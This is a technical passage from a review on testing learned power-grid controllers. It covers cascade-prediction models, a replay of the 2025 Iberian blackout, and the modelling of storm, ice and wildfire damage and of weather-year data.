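### Models that learn to predict cascades

Other researchers train models to predict a cascade's outcome without simulating every step, so that operators or testers can check far more cases. Because real cascades are rare, the training and test data both come from simulators. A high test score therefore shows that a model reproduces its simulator's results well, including any errors caused by what the simulator leaves out.

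Sevak and colleagues trained a neural network on 20,000 AC simulations for each of two test grids. On the 118-bus grid, it explained 95% of the variance in lost load and scored 0.991 out of 1 at identifying failed lines. But only 16% of those simulations led to a cascade, and no cascade lasted more than two rounds. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well the network would predict long cascades, in which early errors can affect every later step.

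*Foundation Models Meet Power Grid Topology for Cascade Prediction* (Biswas and Naeini, 2026) combines a language model with a graph neural network to predict, from the first four steps of a DC cascade, whether the share of lines that fail will be small, medium, large or very large. The system scored 0.94 out of 1 on the 118-bus grid and 0.92 on a 300-bus grid. When trained on the smaller grid and tested on the larger one, it was right 72% of the time, or 83% after calibration with a little data from the larger grid. Always guessing the most common class would be right 44% of the time.

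In 44% of their 118-bus simulations, more than 30% of all lines failed. A simulator's results may no longer be meaningful at that point. Cotilla-Sanchez finds it hard to interpret what happens in his own test grid after 100 of its 120 lines have tripped. A model trained on such data may learn patterns from the part of a cascade that the simulator represents worst.

Zhou, Li and Lu (2026), in *Inductive Power Grid Cascading Failure Analysis with GRU-Gated Graph Attention*, trained a model on DC cascades from a few grids and used it to rank vulnerable lines on others without retraining. The model found more of these lines than two rankings based on the network's structure and electrical properties. However, it takes complete cascades as input, including the round in which each line failed, so cascades must still be simulated or recorded on each new grid. Counting how often each line fails in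 those cascades would be a simple alternative and a stronger baseline than the two rankings.

*Analysis and Mitigation of Cascading Failures Using a Stochastic Interaction Graph* (Guo, Su and colleagues, 2025) estimates how likely one group of outages is to lead to another. It treats each set of lines that fail together as a state. If state B followed state A in 3 of the 10 cases in which anything followed A, the probability of moving from A to B is 0.3. The data exclude cascades that stop after the initial outage, so a tester who used these probabilities to estimate how often outages spread would overestimate the risk. The counts also come from a grid without the new controller, so the tester would need new simulations once the controller changes which lines overload.

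## Replaying past blackouts

A recorded blackout shows how failures spread through a real grid, while a simulated cascade may follow a path that no real grid would take. A tester can replay the blackout with a learned controller operating the grid. As explained earlier, this requires a simulation of the grid as well as the recording.

### Rebuilding the event

Investigators first put all the recordings on one clock, since an error of half a second can reverse the apparent order of two trips. After the blackout in Spain and Portugal on 28 April 2025, they analysed over 300 gigabytes of data, according to heise online's *Blackout in Spain and Portugal followed unusual fluctuations*. Still, in the official final report, quoted in WattClarity's *Final Report released ‘Grid Incident in Spain and Portugal on 28 April’* (2026), the investigators explain that imprecise timestamps made the exact order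 of some events hard to determine, and that some plants had no fault recordings to show why they tripped. The Spanish government's analysis of June 2025 listed a third large trip of 550 MW near Seville, while the final report of March 2026 gives 928 MW across five provinces.

The next task is to rebuild the operating point by finding a power-flow solution that fits the flows, voltages and breaker positions just before the event. Few people have the data for this. Rouco (2026), in *The blackout of the Iberian Peninsula on April 28, 2025*, rebuilt the state of the Spanish grid at 12:30 with data from the power companies Endesa and Iberdrola, and says that public information would not have been enough. Lara, Kroposki and colleagues, in *April 28th 2025 Iberian Blackout*, had no access to the operators' measurements and relied on frequency and voltage recordings from a limited number of places.

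The model also needs the actual settings of plants and relays, which may differ from those the rules require. Red Eléctrica (2025), the Spanish grid operator, says its calculations for that day assumed that all generators would meet their obligations. But many protection settings did not match the requirements, according to *Expert Panel Final Report 28 April 2025 Blackout in Spain and Portugal* (2026), a briefing by ENTSO-E, the association of European grid operators.

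Finally, investigators run the simulation, compare it with the recordings and adjust uncertain parameters until the two agree. A model that matches the recordings may still respond incorrectly to a different action. Suppose a plant trips and the voltage nearby rises by 4 kilovolts (kV). In one model, the plant had been absorbing 200 megavars (MVAr) of reactive power, and each MVAr changes the voltage by 0.02 kV. In another, the figures are 100 MVAr and 0.04 kV. Both match the recording, but if a controller then absorbs 50 MVAr, the voltage falls by 1 kV in the first model and 2 kV in the second. Checking the models against other disturbances on the same grid helps investigators choose between them.

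### Three earlier reconstructions

Replaying the August 1996 blackout in western North America required such tuning. Kosterev, Taylor and Mittelstadt (1999), in *Model Validation for the August 10, 1996 WSCC System Outage*, found that the standard models produced power swings that died out, although the recorded swings had grown until the grid broke apart. They had to change the models of a direct-current line, generator controls and customer load before the simulation matched the recordings.

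On 28 September 2016, storm damage to transmission lines in South Australia caused six voltage dips in about two minutes. Nine wind farms cut their output by a combined 456 MW because their controls limited how many dips they would ride through in a short period. The Australian Energy Market Operator had not known about this limit, and its models did not include it, so a replay with those models would not have reproduced the cut. The operator's later simulations indicated that without this cut, the state would have stayed connected to its neighbour and avoided the blackout.

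The U.S.-Canada task force that investigated the 2003 North American blackout also used a reconstruction to study what other actions would have achieved. It matched a power-flow model to the recorded state of the grid and found that at 15:05, about an hour before the cascade, the grid could have withstood any of more than 800 contingencies. It also estimated that shedding 1,500 MW of load around Cleveland and Akron, before a key line tripped at about 16:06, would have averted the blackout. A test of a learned controller likewise evaluates alternative actions, but the controller has to find them itself, without knowing what comes next.

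### How Spain and Portugal lost power

The April 2025 blackout was the first in Europe to result from overvoltage. In an overvoltage cascade, high voltage makes relays disconnect power plants that are absorbing reactive power. Losing that absorption raises the voltage further, so more plants disconnect.

The grid oscillated twice in the half hour before the collapse. At 12:03 a power-electronic converter caused an oscillation at 0.63 hertz, and at 12:19 generators in Spain and Portugal began to swing against those in the rest of Europe at 0.2 hertz. Operators responded by reducing exports to France and switching in 11 lines. *Effect of Transmission Line Switching on Damping of Interarea Modes* (2026) notes that these actions improved the damping but worsened the overvoltage.

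Both actions raise the voltage because a transmission line both produces and consumes reactive power. Production depends on the voltage, while consumption grows with the square of the current. Suppose a line produces 60 MVAr and consumes 90 MVAr when it carries 700 MW. At 350 MW its consumption falls to about 22 MVAr, so it adds 38 MVAr to the grid.

During the oscillations, operators had also disconnected some shunt reactors, which are coils that absorb reactive power, because the voltage was temporarily low. At 12:32 only about 58% of Spain's reactor capacity was in service. Operators switched reactors by hand and did not have time to connect the rest.

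The voltage rose quickly from 12:32:00. Over the next 48 seconds, large renewable plants reduced their output by about 500 MW. They ran at a fixed power factor, so their reactive power stayed in proportion to their active power, whatever the voltage. At a power factor of 0.98, the ratio is tan(arccos 0.98), or about 0.2, and the grid therefore lost roughly 100 MVAr of absorption. Power Magazine's *Anatomy of a Blackout* gives most of the times for what followed.

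| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12:32:57 | A transformer near Granada trips, disconnecting 355 MW that had been absorbing 165 MVAr |
| 12:33:16 | 727 MW disconnects near Badajoz |
| 12:33:17 to 12:33:18 | 928 MW disconnects in five provinces |
| 12:33:19 | Spain and Portugal start to lose synchronism with the rest of Europe |
| 12:33:21 | The alternating-current lines to France trip |
| 12:33:24 | The direct-current link to France trips, and the grid collapses |

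Spain's rules left little margin for such a rise. They allowed voltages up to 435 kV on the 400 kV network, compared with 420 kV elsewhere in Europe, and generators only had to stay connected up to 435 or 440 kV, depending on their age. Some plants disconnected at lower voltages than the rules allowed.

As generation was lost, the frequency fell and relays shed load, as designed. But disconnected customers stop consuming reactive power and the lines carry less current, and both effects raise the voltage. Lara and colleagues say the relays also disconnected small generators and the pumps of hydroelectric plants, which made things worse. In the investigators' simulations, a larger reserve of reactive power could have prevented the cascade, but higher inertia would not have kept Spain and Portugal synchronised.

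### When the controller takes over

A tester replaying this event has to choose when the controller takes over. A controller that starts at 12:32:00 would have 57 seconds before the first large trip, while one that starts at 12:33:16 would have about five seconds before the lines to France opened. The grid went from the start of the voltage rise to collapse in 84 seconds, so a controller that acts once every five minutes, as in the Grid2Op benchmark described earlier, would probably make no decision during that time.

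Taking over at noon would give the controller many more options. Rouco estimated how much generation could disconnect before the voltage at a substation near Seville rose uncontrollably. The margin was 1,268 MW at 12:30, but it would have been 2,964 MW without the line and reactor switching of the previous half hour, or 2,758 MW with the power stations that ran two days later, which included five gas plants in Andalusia. The three large trips totalled 2,010 MW, so either change might have kept the voltage under control. However, undoing the switching would also have removed its damping effect. Endesa and Iberdrola, which commissioned the study, own power stations in Spain and so had an interest in its findings about the grid operator.

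An early takeover is harder to simulate because the tester must also decide what the human operators would have done alongside the controller. They made more than 100 manual switching actions that morning, according to EPRI's *Review of the Iberian Peninsula incident investigation* (2026), which Endesa and Iberdrola also sponsored. Some of those actions would have made no sense once the controller had changed the voltage.

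A tester replaying a blackout has to decide which recorded changes to use as inputs and which to recompute. The 500 MW reduction in renewable output can be an input. The simulator should compute most of the roughly 317 MW rise in net load, because the rise came partly from rooftop solar panels disconnecting at high voltage, which a better controller could have prevented. Another 208 MW of small wind and solar plants reduced output or disconnected for unknown reasons. If the tester treats this loss as an input, no controller can prevent it, but if the simulator omits it, the test is too easy. Running both versions shows whether the choice affects the result.

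First, the tester should also run the replay without the controller to check that the blackout occurs. Otherwise, the controller could get credit for preventing a collapse that would not have happened in the simulation anyway.

### Useful measurements and actions in the last minute

When the transformer near Granada tripped, there was an overvoltage on its 220 kV side, but the voltage on its 400 kV side was 417.9 kV, below even the stricter European limit. A controller that received only 400 kV measurements would therefore not have detected the overvoltage there.

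Albustami and Taha (2025), in *The Iberian Blackout*, examined how much information is needed to anticipate such trips. They developed a method that predicts the voltage at each plant's relay after a possible event, and tested it on 185 events in four test grids. With direct measurements at the relays, the method could guarantee that 110 of the events would cause no further trips. When it instead calculated those voltages from the transformer settings and each plant's power output, the number fell to 61. Without the power output measurements, it could guarantee none.

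The right actions also differ from those for an overloaded line. Closing lines, curtailing renewable plants and shedding load can all relieve overloads, but here all three would tend to raise the voltage. For example, curtailing a plant by 100 MW at a power factor of 0.98 would remove about 20 MVAr of absorption. A controller trained mainly on overloads could therefore have sped up the collapse.

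The grid needed to absorb more reactive power within seconds. In one of Albustami and Taha's tests, having the renewable plants absorb an extra 73 MVAr prevented all four trips. In another, the loss of a load pushed the voltage at a plant above its relay's threshold within 5 milliseconds, before any device could respond. Reactors that take 30 seconds to switch by hand made no difference in these one-second tests, but a controller able to switch them automatically could have done so in the 57 seconds before the Granada trip.

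A controller could have given such commands only if the equipment allowed it. According to EPRI (2025), Spanish rules had required renewable plants to be capable of voltage control for many years, but this capability was not used. A replay that lets a learned controller adjust every plant's reactive power therefore tests both the controller and the new connections to the plants. To measure their effects separately, the tester can repeat the replay with a simple rule that uses the same connections, such as "absorb more when the voltage is high", and compare the results.

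### The same mechanism on another grid

Albustami and Taha also simulated an overvoltage cascade on an artificial 2,000-bus grid, which they state is not a model of Spain and Portugal. They first posted the study in November 2025 and have since revised it to use the official final report.

At first the grid was too robust. In 57 simulations, a few plants tripped but the grid lost no load. The researchers then made it more like Spain's by adding renewable plants and small solar installations, running fewer conventional generators, weakening the connection to neighbouring areas and adding 1,600 MVAr of reactive supply. In this version, the renewable plants began a 708 MW reduction in output over 48 seconds. The first plant tripped after 15 seconds, and 14 more followed within two seconds. The area soon separated from its neighbours, and relays shed 6,600 MW of load in half a second. This drove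 the voltage at the plants up to 131% of nominal, and the remaining plants tripped.

Changing one condition at a time showed which conditions the collapse depended on. The margin in the table is the gap between the most exposed plant's initial voltage and its relay's threshold, as a share of nominal voltage.

| Change | First plant trip | Plants lost before separation | Separation after first trip |
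|---|---|---|---|
| None (1% margin) | 15.2 s | 16 | 4.1 s |
| No reduction in output | None | 0 | None |
| Plants adjust reactive power to the voltage | None | 0 | None |
| Absorption continues after plants trip | 15.2 s | 6 | 40.0 s |
| Relays trip after 0.05 s | 14.2 s | 26 | 2.3 s |
| 2% margin | 22.7 s | 14 | 9.9 s |
| 4% margin | 79.5 s | 1 | 2.3 s |

A simple automatic response by the plants prevented every plant trip, so a learned controller would need a further advantage to be worth using for this event. With a 4% margin the cascade hardly started, but the area still separated because of a growing oscillation, which a controller monitoring only voltage would miss.

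These simulations reproduce the chain of causes that led to the collapse, but they do not replay the actual event, because the places, sizes and times differ. The first trip in the model came after 15 seconds instead of 57, and at a plant named after Seville, not Granada. The model lost 2,870 MW of large plants within 1.8 seconds, faster than Spain did, and its connection to neighbouring areas was stronger. Albustami and Taha have not yet compared their method with field measurements.

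Even the official investigation did not fully reproduce the voltage rise. According to Albustami and Taha, the voltage at Granada rose by 16 to 17 kV in about a minute, but the investigators' static models account for only 3 to 4 kV. A tester using such a model would have to impose the rest, and a controller could not prevent that part. For now, simulations like this one are better suited to testing whether a controller can stop an overvoltage cascade in general than to showing whether it would have prevented the blackout in Spain and Portugal.

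### What one event can show

No published study appears to have tested a learned controller on a reconstruction of a real blackout. *Blackout Mitigation via Physics-guided RL* (2024) and *RL for Mitigating Cascading Failures* (2024) both cite the 2003 blackout, but neither seems to replay it. The Grid2Op competitions would not be suitable for replaying the Iberian blackout, because in them the simulator, rather than the learned controller, controls voltage.

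Failing a well-validated replay is strong evidence that a controller has a weakness, however rare the event is. Passing one barely constrains the probability of failure, because the formula for campaigns without failures gives a 95% upper bound of 1 − 0.05 = 0.95 for a single run.

Replaying only blackouts also biases comparisons with human operators in the controller's favor, because it includes only days on which the existing arrangements failed. A fair comparison also needs other days, when operators may have handled disturbances that the controller would not have. For instance, Rouco describes how voltages in Spain swung by tens of kilovolts within minutes on 22 and 24 April 2025 without causing a blackout.

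Hindsight is harder to remove, because anyone who designs a controller now knows that voltages behind the transformers mattered and that load shedding made things worse. That knowledge may shape their choice of measurements, actions and reward, even if they never train the controller on the event. Success in the replay then shows that they fixed a known problem, which is useful, but it doesn't show that the controller would have coped in April 2025. A better test is an event that played no part in the design. Lara and colleagues point to the Chilean blackout of February 2025, which had a similar sequence of high voltages and lost reactive control. A team that developed its controller on the Iberian event could keep a reconstruction of the Chilean one for the final test.

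### Varying the event

A controller can pass a single replay by learning when to act, for example by absorbing reactive power 50 seconds after the start. Varying the event makes this harder. The tester can change details that the record leaves uncertain, such as relay settings and the order of trips. The tester can also change conditions that could easily have been different that day, such as which lines were in service or how fast renewable output fell. The changes have to be consistent with one another. For example, if more lines are in service, the simulator has to recompute the voltages and damping before the event begins.

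Suppose a controller prevents the blackout in 900 of 1,000 variations. The pattern of the 100 failures is more informative than the 10% failure rate. If nearly all of them occur when reactors take more than 20 seconds to connect, engineers know which delay to reduce, and testers know where to look for the boundary between survival and collapse. The 10% is not a failure probability for future events, since all 1,000 runs come from one afternoon in Spain.

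## From storms, ice and fire to lists of failed equipment

Outage records contain few severe storms, and a replay covers only one event. To get more cases, a tester can simulate the weather and work out which equipment it would break. Most models of this kind follow the same steps.

1. Generate a hazard field, which gives the wind speed, ice thickness or extent of a fire at each place and time.
2. Read off the intensity at each tower, line and substation.
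3. Convert it into a probability of failure with a fragility curve.
4. Draw random numbers to decide which components fail, and when.
5. Draw a repair time for each failed component.

The result is a timed list of outages for one scenario. The same weather must also determine the load, wind and solar output and, in cold spells, generator failures.

### Fragility curves

The usual fragility curve for wind is lognormal:

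P(failure at wind speed w) = Φ[ln(w / m) / β]

Here Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution, and the median m is the wind speed at which half the components would fail. When the spread β is small, nearly all components fail within a narrow range of speeds. A larger β makes the probability rise more gradually, so some components fail in winds much weaker than m.

In *Fragility curves for power transmission towers in Odisha, India*, Raj, Kumar and Bhatia (2021) fitted such a curve to damage from Cyclone Fani, which brought down 87 high-voltage towers and partly damaged 41 in 2019. They estimated the gust speed at each of the state's 41,814 towers, sorted the towers into 30 groups by gust speed, and compared the share that failed in each group. Their curve for collapse has m = 292.5 km/h and β = 0.104. It gives a tower a 6.6% chance of collapse at 250 km/h but only 0.6% at 225 km/h,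 so a 10% error in wind speed can change the estimated probability elevenfold.

Such errors are likely, because Raj and colleagues had to estimate the gusts from models of the cyclone. Uncertainty about wind speed alone gave a 95% range for the median of 256 to 335 km/h, while the small number of damaged towers alone gave 286 to 304 km/h. If the 30 groups were equal in size, none can have lost more than about 6% of its towers, so the median is an extrapolation. *Cyclone preparedness strategies for regional power transmission systems* (2021) simulated Fani using curves derived from Fani itself. On average, 132 towers were damaged in the simulation, compared with 128 in reality. This confirms that the curves fit Fani, but not that they would fit another cyclone.

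Engineers can also derive curves from structural analysis or expert judgement. *Fragility Modeling of Power Grid Infrastructure for Addressing Climate Change Risks* (Karagiannakis, Panteli and Argyroudis, 2025) compares the methods. Damage records include every type of failure that occurred, but few exist for the strongest winds. Structural analysis can cover any wind speed, direction or degree of corrosion, but only the types of failure that the engineer includes. For example, one structural study found towers weaker than conductors, while several studies based on records and judgement found the reverse, possibly because they reflected the damage that falling trees do to lines. Expert judgement can fill gaps in the data, but its biases are hard to control.

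Raj and colleagues compared their curve with three others. The last column of the table applies each curve to a gust of 217 km/h.

| Towers | Method | m (km/h) | β | Failure probability at 217 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas | Damage records | 284 | 0.035 | Almost 0 |
| Odisha | Damage records | 292.5 | 0.104 | 0.2% |
| United Kingdom | Structural analysis | 294 | 0.25 | 11% |
| China | Structural analysis | 223.5 | 0.04 | 23% |

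The first three medians are within 4% of each other, but the probabilities at 217 km/h differ widely. The Texas figure is also misleading, because Raj and colleagues matched a lognormal curve to two points of an exponential formula. *Strengthening Infrastructure Resilience to Hurricanes* (2024) gives the formula as 2 × 10⁻⁷ × e^(0.0834x), which yields 1.5% at 217 km/h if x is in miles per hour. Most towers in a storm experience winds well below the median, so a tester should check the lower end of the curve and run the campaign with more than one curve.

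### Towers and lines that fail together

A line fails if any one of its towers does. Suppose it has 200 towers, each with a 0.002 probability of failing at a given gust. If they fail independently, the line fails with probability

1 − 0.998²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.33

If the 200 towers all fail together or not at all, a storm brings them all down with probability 0.002. If they fail independently, many storms bring down one or two. The expected number of collapsed towers is 0.4 in both cases.

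Real lines fall between these extremes. Towers on the same line often share a design and age, and if a storm is stronger than forecast, it is probably stronger at all of them. But one tower may have a corroded joint or stand on an exposed ridge. If shared factors account for half the variance in the margin between wind and strength, measured on a logarithmic scale, the line has about an 11% chance of failing.

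Correlation within a line therefore makes that line less likely to fail, but many lines are more likely to fail at once when conditions are correlated between them. Li, Zhang and colleagues studied this second effect in *Spatially Dependent Sampling of Component Failures for Power System Preventive Control* (2025) by simulating Hurricane Harvey on an artificial Texas grid with 2,749 lines. They treated the forecast errors in the storm's pressure, size, position and movement as random, and each error changed the wind at many lines together. They compared 10,000 of these scenarios with 10,000 in which components failed independently. Each line failed about equally often in both sets, but the correlated set had more scenarios with very many failures.

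Li and colleagues then used the ten worst scenarios from each set to plan which generators to run. Only the plan from the correlated set handled the most severe test cases well, but it cost 18% more on average than keeping a 10% reserve. All the test cases came from the correlated model, so the experiment shows how much worse plans perform when they ignore correlation, assuming that model is right. It doesn't measure how strong the correlation is in real storms.

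### Hurricanes

A few numbers are enough to calculate a hurricane's approximate wind field. In a simple form of the widely used Holland model, the wind speed at distance r from the centre is

V(r) = √[(BΔp / ρ) x e^(−x)], where x = (R / r)^B

Here Δp is the pressure difference between the storm's surroundings and its centre, ρ is the density of air, R is the distance from the centre at which the wind is strongest, and B sets the shape of the wind profile. With B = 1.3, the wind at 2R is 86% of the maximum. If the maximum is 250 km/h, a tower's chance of collapse on the Odisha curve falls from 6.6% at R to 0.14% at 2R. Most of the damage is therefore close to the track, and a small change in the track can change which lines are hit.

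Stürmer, Plietzsch and colleagues (2023), in *Protecting the Texas power grid from tropical cyclones*, simulated seven historical storms crossing an artificial 2,000-bus Texas grid, 10,000 times each, in five-minute steps. They gave each 161-metre segment of line an hourly failure rate that rises with the force of the wind. After each failure, they computed the resulting cascade with DC power flow before moving the storm forward. Some runs lost 20 to 30 gigawatts (GW) out of 67. These losses occurred in one or a few steps, when a cascade cut off Houston or the north-west. They tuned the failure rate to reproduce reported outages, so agreement with those reports is not independent evidence for the model.

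Using a failure rate per hour avoids the common error of applying a storm's full failure probability again at every time step. Suppose a fragility curve gives a tower a 1% chance of failing in a storm's peak wind, which lasts an hour. If the simulator applies this 1% every five minutes, the tower's chance of failing during that hour becomes 1 − 0.99¹², or about 11%. Xu, Lin and colleagues (2024) avoid this error in *Hazard resistance-based spatiotemporal risk analysis for distribution network outages during hurricanes* by converting each component's failure probability into a fixed resistance. The component fails when the wind exceeds that resistance. They report that this method reproduced the outages from Hurricane Fiona in Puerto Rico better than repeated draws did.

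In *Tropical cyclone-blackout-heatwave compound hazard resilience in a changing climate*, Feng, Ouyang and Lin (2022) calibrated another model, covering the Houston area, on Hurricane Ike (2008) and tested it on Hurricane Harvey (2017). It predicted that 63% of residents would still have no power five days after Ike and 1% five days after Harvey, which agreed with observations. The average error across census tracts was below 10% for both storms. But damage to local distribution networks caused most of the simulated outages, and burying transmission lines made little difference, so the match is weak evidence that the model correctly predicts which transmission lines fail.

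Checking individual lines is difficult because utilities generally do not publish detailed outage records. *Recovering Plausible Transmission Outage Scenarios* (2026) notes that public data give only one outage total per county. It therefore generates several plausible sets of failed lines for each past storm, and a tester could run a controller on all of them.

### Straight-line winds

Thunderstorms can produce strong winds that do not rotate, known as straight-line winds. In August 2020, one such storm cut power to about 1.4 million customers in the US Midwest. *Electrical Power Grid Reliability Assessment Exposed to Straight Line Winds* (Adhikari and Hasnat, 2026) placed the 118-bus test grid on a map of Wyoming and generated 20,000 scenarios with at least one failed line. On average, the wind removed 1.32 lines and the resulting cascade removed another 8.58. About 66% of the scenarios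 lost load, and the average loss over all scenarios was 38 MW out of 4,242 MW.

In 73.7% of the scenarios, the wind removed only one line, and in 0.7% it removed four or more. These shares follow almost entirely from the assumption that lines fail independently. A Poisson distribution with the same average, excluding cases with no failures, gives 73.5% and 0.7%. The study therefore provides no evidence about how often a real storm takes out several lines at once.

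The wind speeds come from annual averages at 19 weather stations, with a standard distribution around each average, so the model does not simulate a storm crossing the state. It represents each line by only its two ends. The test grid has no line ratings, so Adhikari and Hasnat derived limits from its normal flows, and different limits could make the cascades much larger or smaller. The study's method is more useful for a controller test than its outage probabilities are.

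### Ice storms

Ice adds weight to a line and gives the wind a larger surface to push against. *Risk-informed Resilience Planning of Transmission Systems Against Ice Storms* (2023) calculates its thickness r with

r = [h / (πρᵢ)] √[(Pρ_w)² + (3.6vL)²]

where h is the duration in hours, P the precipitation in millimetres per hour, v the wind speed in metres per second, and L the liquid water in the air in grams per cubic metre. The densities of ice and water, ρᵢ and ρ_w, are about 0.9 and 1 grams per cubic centimetre. Six hours of freezing rain at 2.5 millimetres an hour leaves 5.3 millimetres of ice in still air. With a wind of 8 metres per second and L = 0.15, it leaves 10.6 millimetres. On a conductor 30 millimetres thick, this increases the width facing the wind by about 70%.

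Drawing ice and wind separately would therefore miss dangerous combinations. *A Comparative Multi-Hazard Risk Assessment of the US High-Voltage Transmission Network* (2026) combines them in the 0-to-5 Sperry-Piltz index. The paper uses estimates of the ice and wind expected once in 50 years in each state, extrapolated from 18 years of data from 883 weather stations. These estimates do not show which lines would ice up in the same storm.

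In November 2005, wet snow and wind brought down 82 towers in the Münsterland region of Germany, and 250,000 people lost power for four to six days. Karagiannakis and colleagues note that ageing had weakened the towers, so a fragility curve for new towers would have understated the risk. Ice and snow can also cause outages without overloading a line with their weight. In the snowstorm of October 2011 in the north-eastern United States, 74 transmission lines went out of service, but *A Comprehensive Review* (2024) attributes only six of these outages to snow and ice building up directly on equipment.

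### Wildfires and preventive shutoffs

Heat from a nearby fire makes conductors sag and reduces the current they can safely carry. Smoke and ionised air can let current jump from a line to the ground, which trips the line but may not damage it. Flames can also destroy wooden poles. *Dynamic Transmission Line Switching Amidst Wildfire-Prone Weather Under Decision-Dependent Uncertainty* (2025) reports that lines in Guizhou, China, tripped 44 times in February 2010, mostly because of faults to ground in wildfire-prone conditions. *Multi-Scenario and Stochastic Thermo-Electro-Mechanical Modeling of Failure in Power Transmission Lines* (2024) used a physical model of a damaged conductor and found that a close fire raised the failure probability to 20%.

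A line's chance of failing near a fire also depends on how much power it carries, which the controller's actions affect. The simulator therefore has to calculate this chance during the run.

*Reinforcement Learning based Proactive Control for Transmission Grid Resilience to Wildfire* (Kadir, Majumder and colleagues, 2021) trains a controller to operate a 24-bus grid during a wildfire. The simulator divides the landscape into cells. If two neighbours of an unburnt cell are on fire and each has a 30% chance of igniting it, the cell catches fire with probability 1 − 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.51. A line goes out of service when fire reaches any of its cells. The learned controller adjusts generators to reduce the flow on threatened lines, and a hand-written rule then switches those lines off early. This reduced lost load in the paper's tests. But the simulator treats a line as either available or lost, so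 it does not test how the controller handles reduced capacity or repeated trips caused by smoke.

Utilities also switch off undamaged lines in dry, windy weather to prevent them from starting fires. In October 2019, a California utility cut power to about 2.5 million people, and full restoration took over a month, partly because of inspections. A shutoff is a decision, so a fragility curve cannot predict it. *Balancing Wildfire Risk and Power Outages through Optimized Power Shut-Offs* (2020) assigns an ignition risk to each 10 km of line and weighs the total risk against the outages.

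If the utility decides on shutoffs, the tester can apply the utility's rules to the simulated weather and give the controller the same notice that operators would get. If the controller decides, the score must include the risk of ignition, because otherwise a controller could get the best score by keeping every line in service, even if those lines start fires.

### Repair times

*Strengthening Infrastructure Resilience to Hurricanes* draws repair times from normal distributions, with a mean of 72 hours and a standard deviation of 36 hours for towers, and a mean of 48 hours and a standard deviation of 24 hours for lines. About 2% of these draws would be negative, so the tester has to truncate the distributions or use another type. *A Comprehensive Framework based on Dynamic and Steady State Analysis* (2022) assumes lines take only one-fifth as long to repair as towers, which shows how uncertain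 these inputs are.

Independent draws also ignore the shortage of crews after a large storm. If 80 towers collapse and each of ten crews takes three days per tower, the last repair finishes after 24 days. A month after Hurricane Maria hit Puerto Rico in 2017, only 20% of the island's transmission lines were back in service. Li and colleagues keep every failed line out of service for the rest of their 24-hour simulation because crews cannot work on high-voltage lines until the storm has passed. In the Grid2Op benchmark described earlier, attacked lines become available again after about two hours on average, so a controller that does well there may have little training on outages that accumulate.

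### Time to act between failures

A controller can do more when there is more time between failures. In the earlier four-line example, lines A and B fail together, and the controller must shed 140 MW of load to save C and D because generators in the region can add only 10 MW a minute. If B fails five minutes after A, a controller that starts adjusting the generators as soon as A fails needs to shed only 90 MW, and if B fails 16 minutes or more after A, it doesn't need to shed any.

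Combining all of a storm's damage into one event would therefore make the test too hard and give the controller no chance to prepare for the next failure. It can also misidentify the most critical lines. When Stürmer and colleagues removed all the damaged lines at once, the distribution of total lost load stayed about the same, but only six of the 20 most critical lines were the same as in the step-by-step simulation.

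The controller should receive the forecast that would have been available at each moment, including its errors. If it receives the simulated storm's actual track instead, it could start preparing for the loss of B before any real operator would know that B was in danger.

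## Weather years and generated series of load, wind and solar power

Weather can strain a grid without breaking any equipment. In a cold, dark and windless week, customers need more power than usual while wind and solar plants produce very little. Testers usually take such conditions from a weather year, a year of consistent hourly weather data converted into series of load, wind and solar power.

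### From weather to megawatts

Most weather years come from a reanalysis, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physical weather model. ERA5, a widely used reanalysis, gives hourly values on a grid of about 25 km. In *Which wind and solar modelling choices matter?*, Karkossa, Grochowicz and colleagues (2026) converted 85 years of ERA5 data into hourly wind and solar output for 33 European countries.

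For wind, they start with the speed at 100 metres and extrapolate it to the height h of the turbine's hub:

v(h) = v(100) × ln(h / z) / ln(100 / z)

Here z is the roughness length, which is larger over forest than over water. With z = 0.1 metres, the wind at 150 metres is 5.9% stronger than at 100 metres. Below its maximum output, a turbine's power grows roughly with the cube of the wind speed, so it would produce about 19% more at the greater height. A power curve converts wind speed into output. Solar output is calculated from the sunlight reaching the tilted panel, with the panel's efficiency adjusted for temperature. Load also depends on temperature, through heating and cooling.

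The load, wind and solar series must all come from the same weather. Suppose 5% of winter days are very cold and 5% are nearly windless. If a tester took load from one year and wind from another, the two conditions would coincide on 0.25% of days. If 30% of the very cold days are also nearly windless, the correct figure is 1.5%, six times as high. The weather must also be consistent across countries. *Leveraging Climate Services to Build Climate Resilient Power Systems* (Dubus, Troccoli and colleagues, 2026) raises the concern that large weather systems affect several countries at once. Drawing each country's weather separately would make imports look more dependable than they are.

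European grid operators combine weather years with random equipment outages. According to ENTSO-E's *Presentation of ERAA 2025 Results Public Webinar*, N climate years and M outage draws give M × N sample years. These sample years contain only N different years of weather, however large M is. If the outage draws do not depend on temperature, the sample years also miss the cold-weather failures described earlier.

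Converting weather data into power output adds uncertainty. Karkossa and colleagues changed one assumption at a time. Raising the hubs of onshore turbines to 150 metres increased the average capacity factor by 3 to 11 percentage points, and correcting ERA5's wind speeds added about 8 points in Spain and Italy. In a model of a net-zero European grid, such choices changed the required capacity by up to 480 GW, about as much as switching between the most difficult weather years.

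The choices made in converting weather data to power barely changed how often wind and solar droughts occurred, partly because of how a drought is defined. It is a period below the 5th percentile for the time of year, and that percentile is calculated separately for each version of the data. A controller that copes with one version may face a much larger shortage in another, so a tester should vary the conversion as well as the weather year.

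### What 80 years of weather can contain

If an event has a 1% chance of happening in any year, and years are independent, the probability that an 80-year record contains it at least once is

1 − 0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 0.55

So 45% of such records would contain no 1-in-100-year event. Another 19% would contain two or more, making the event look at least two and a half times as common as it is. Only 8% of the records would contain a 1-in-1,000-year event.

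*Frequency and duration of low-wind-power events in Germany* (2020) describes a period of nearly ten consecutive days in which German onshore wind power averaged less than 10% of capacity, and warns that studies using a single weather year are likely to miss such events.

*Resilience metrics to guide back-up investments in the power system* (Grochowicz, Bloomfield and Victoria, 2026) uses 80 years of ERA5 weather, from 1941 to 2021. Each year runs from July to June, which keeps winters whole. For each year, a model finds the cheapest net-zero European power system that could supply all load in every hour. The paper locates the hardest periods with the shadow price, the extra cost of supplying one more megawatt-hour at a given place and time. It counts a "system-defining event" when load multiplied by shadow price adds up to at least €100 billion within 14 days.

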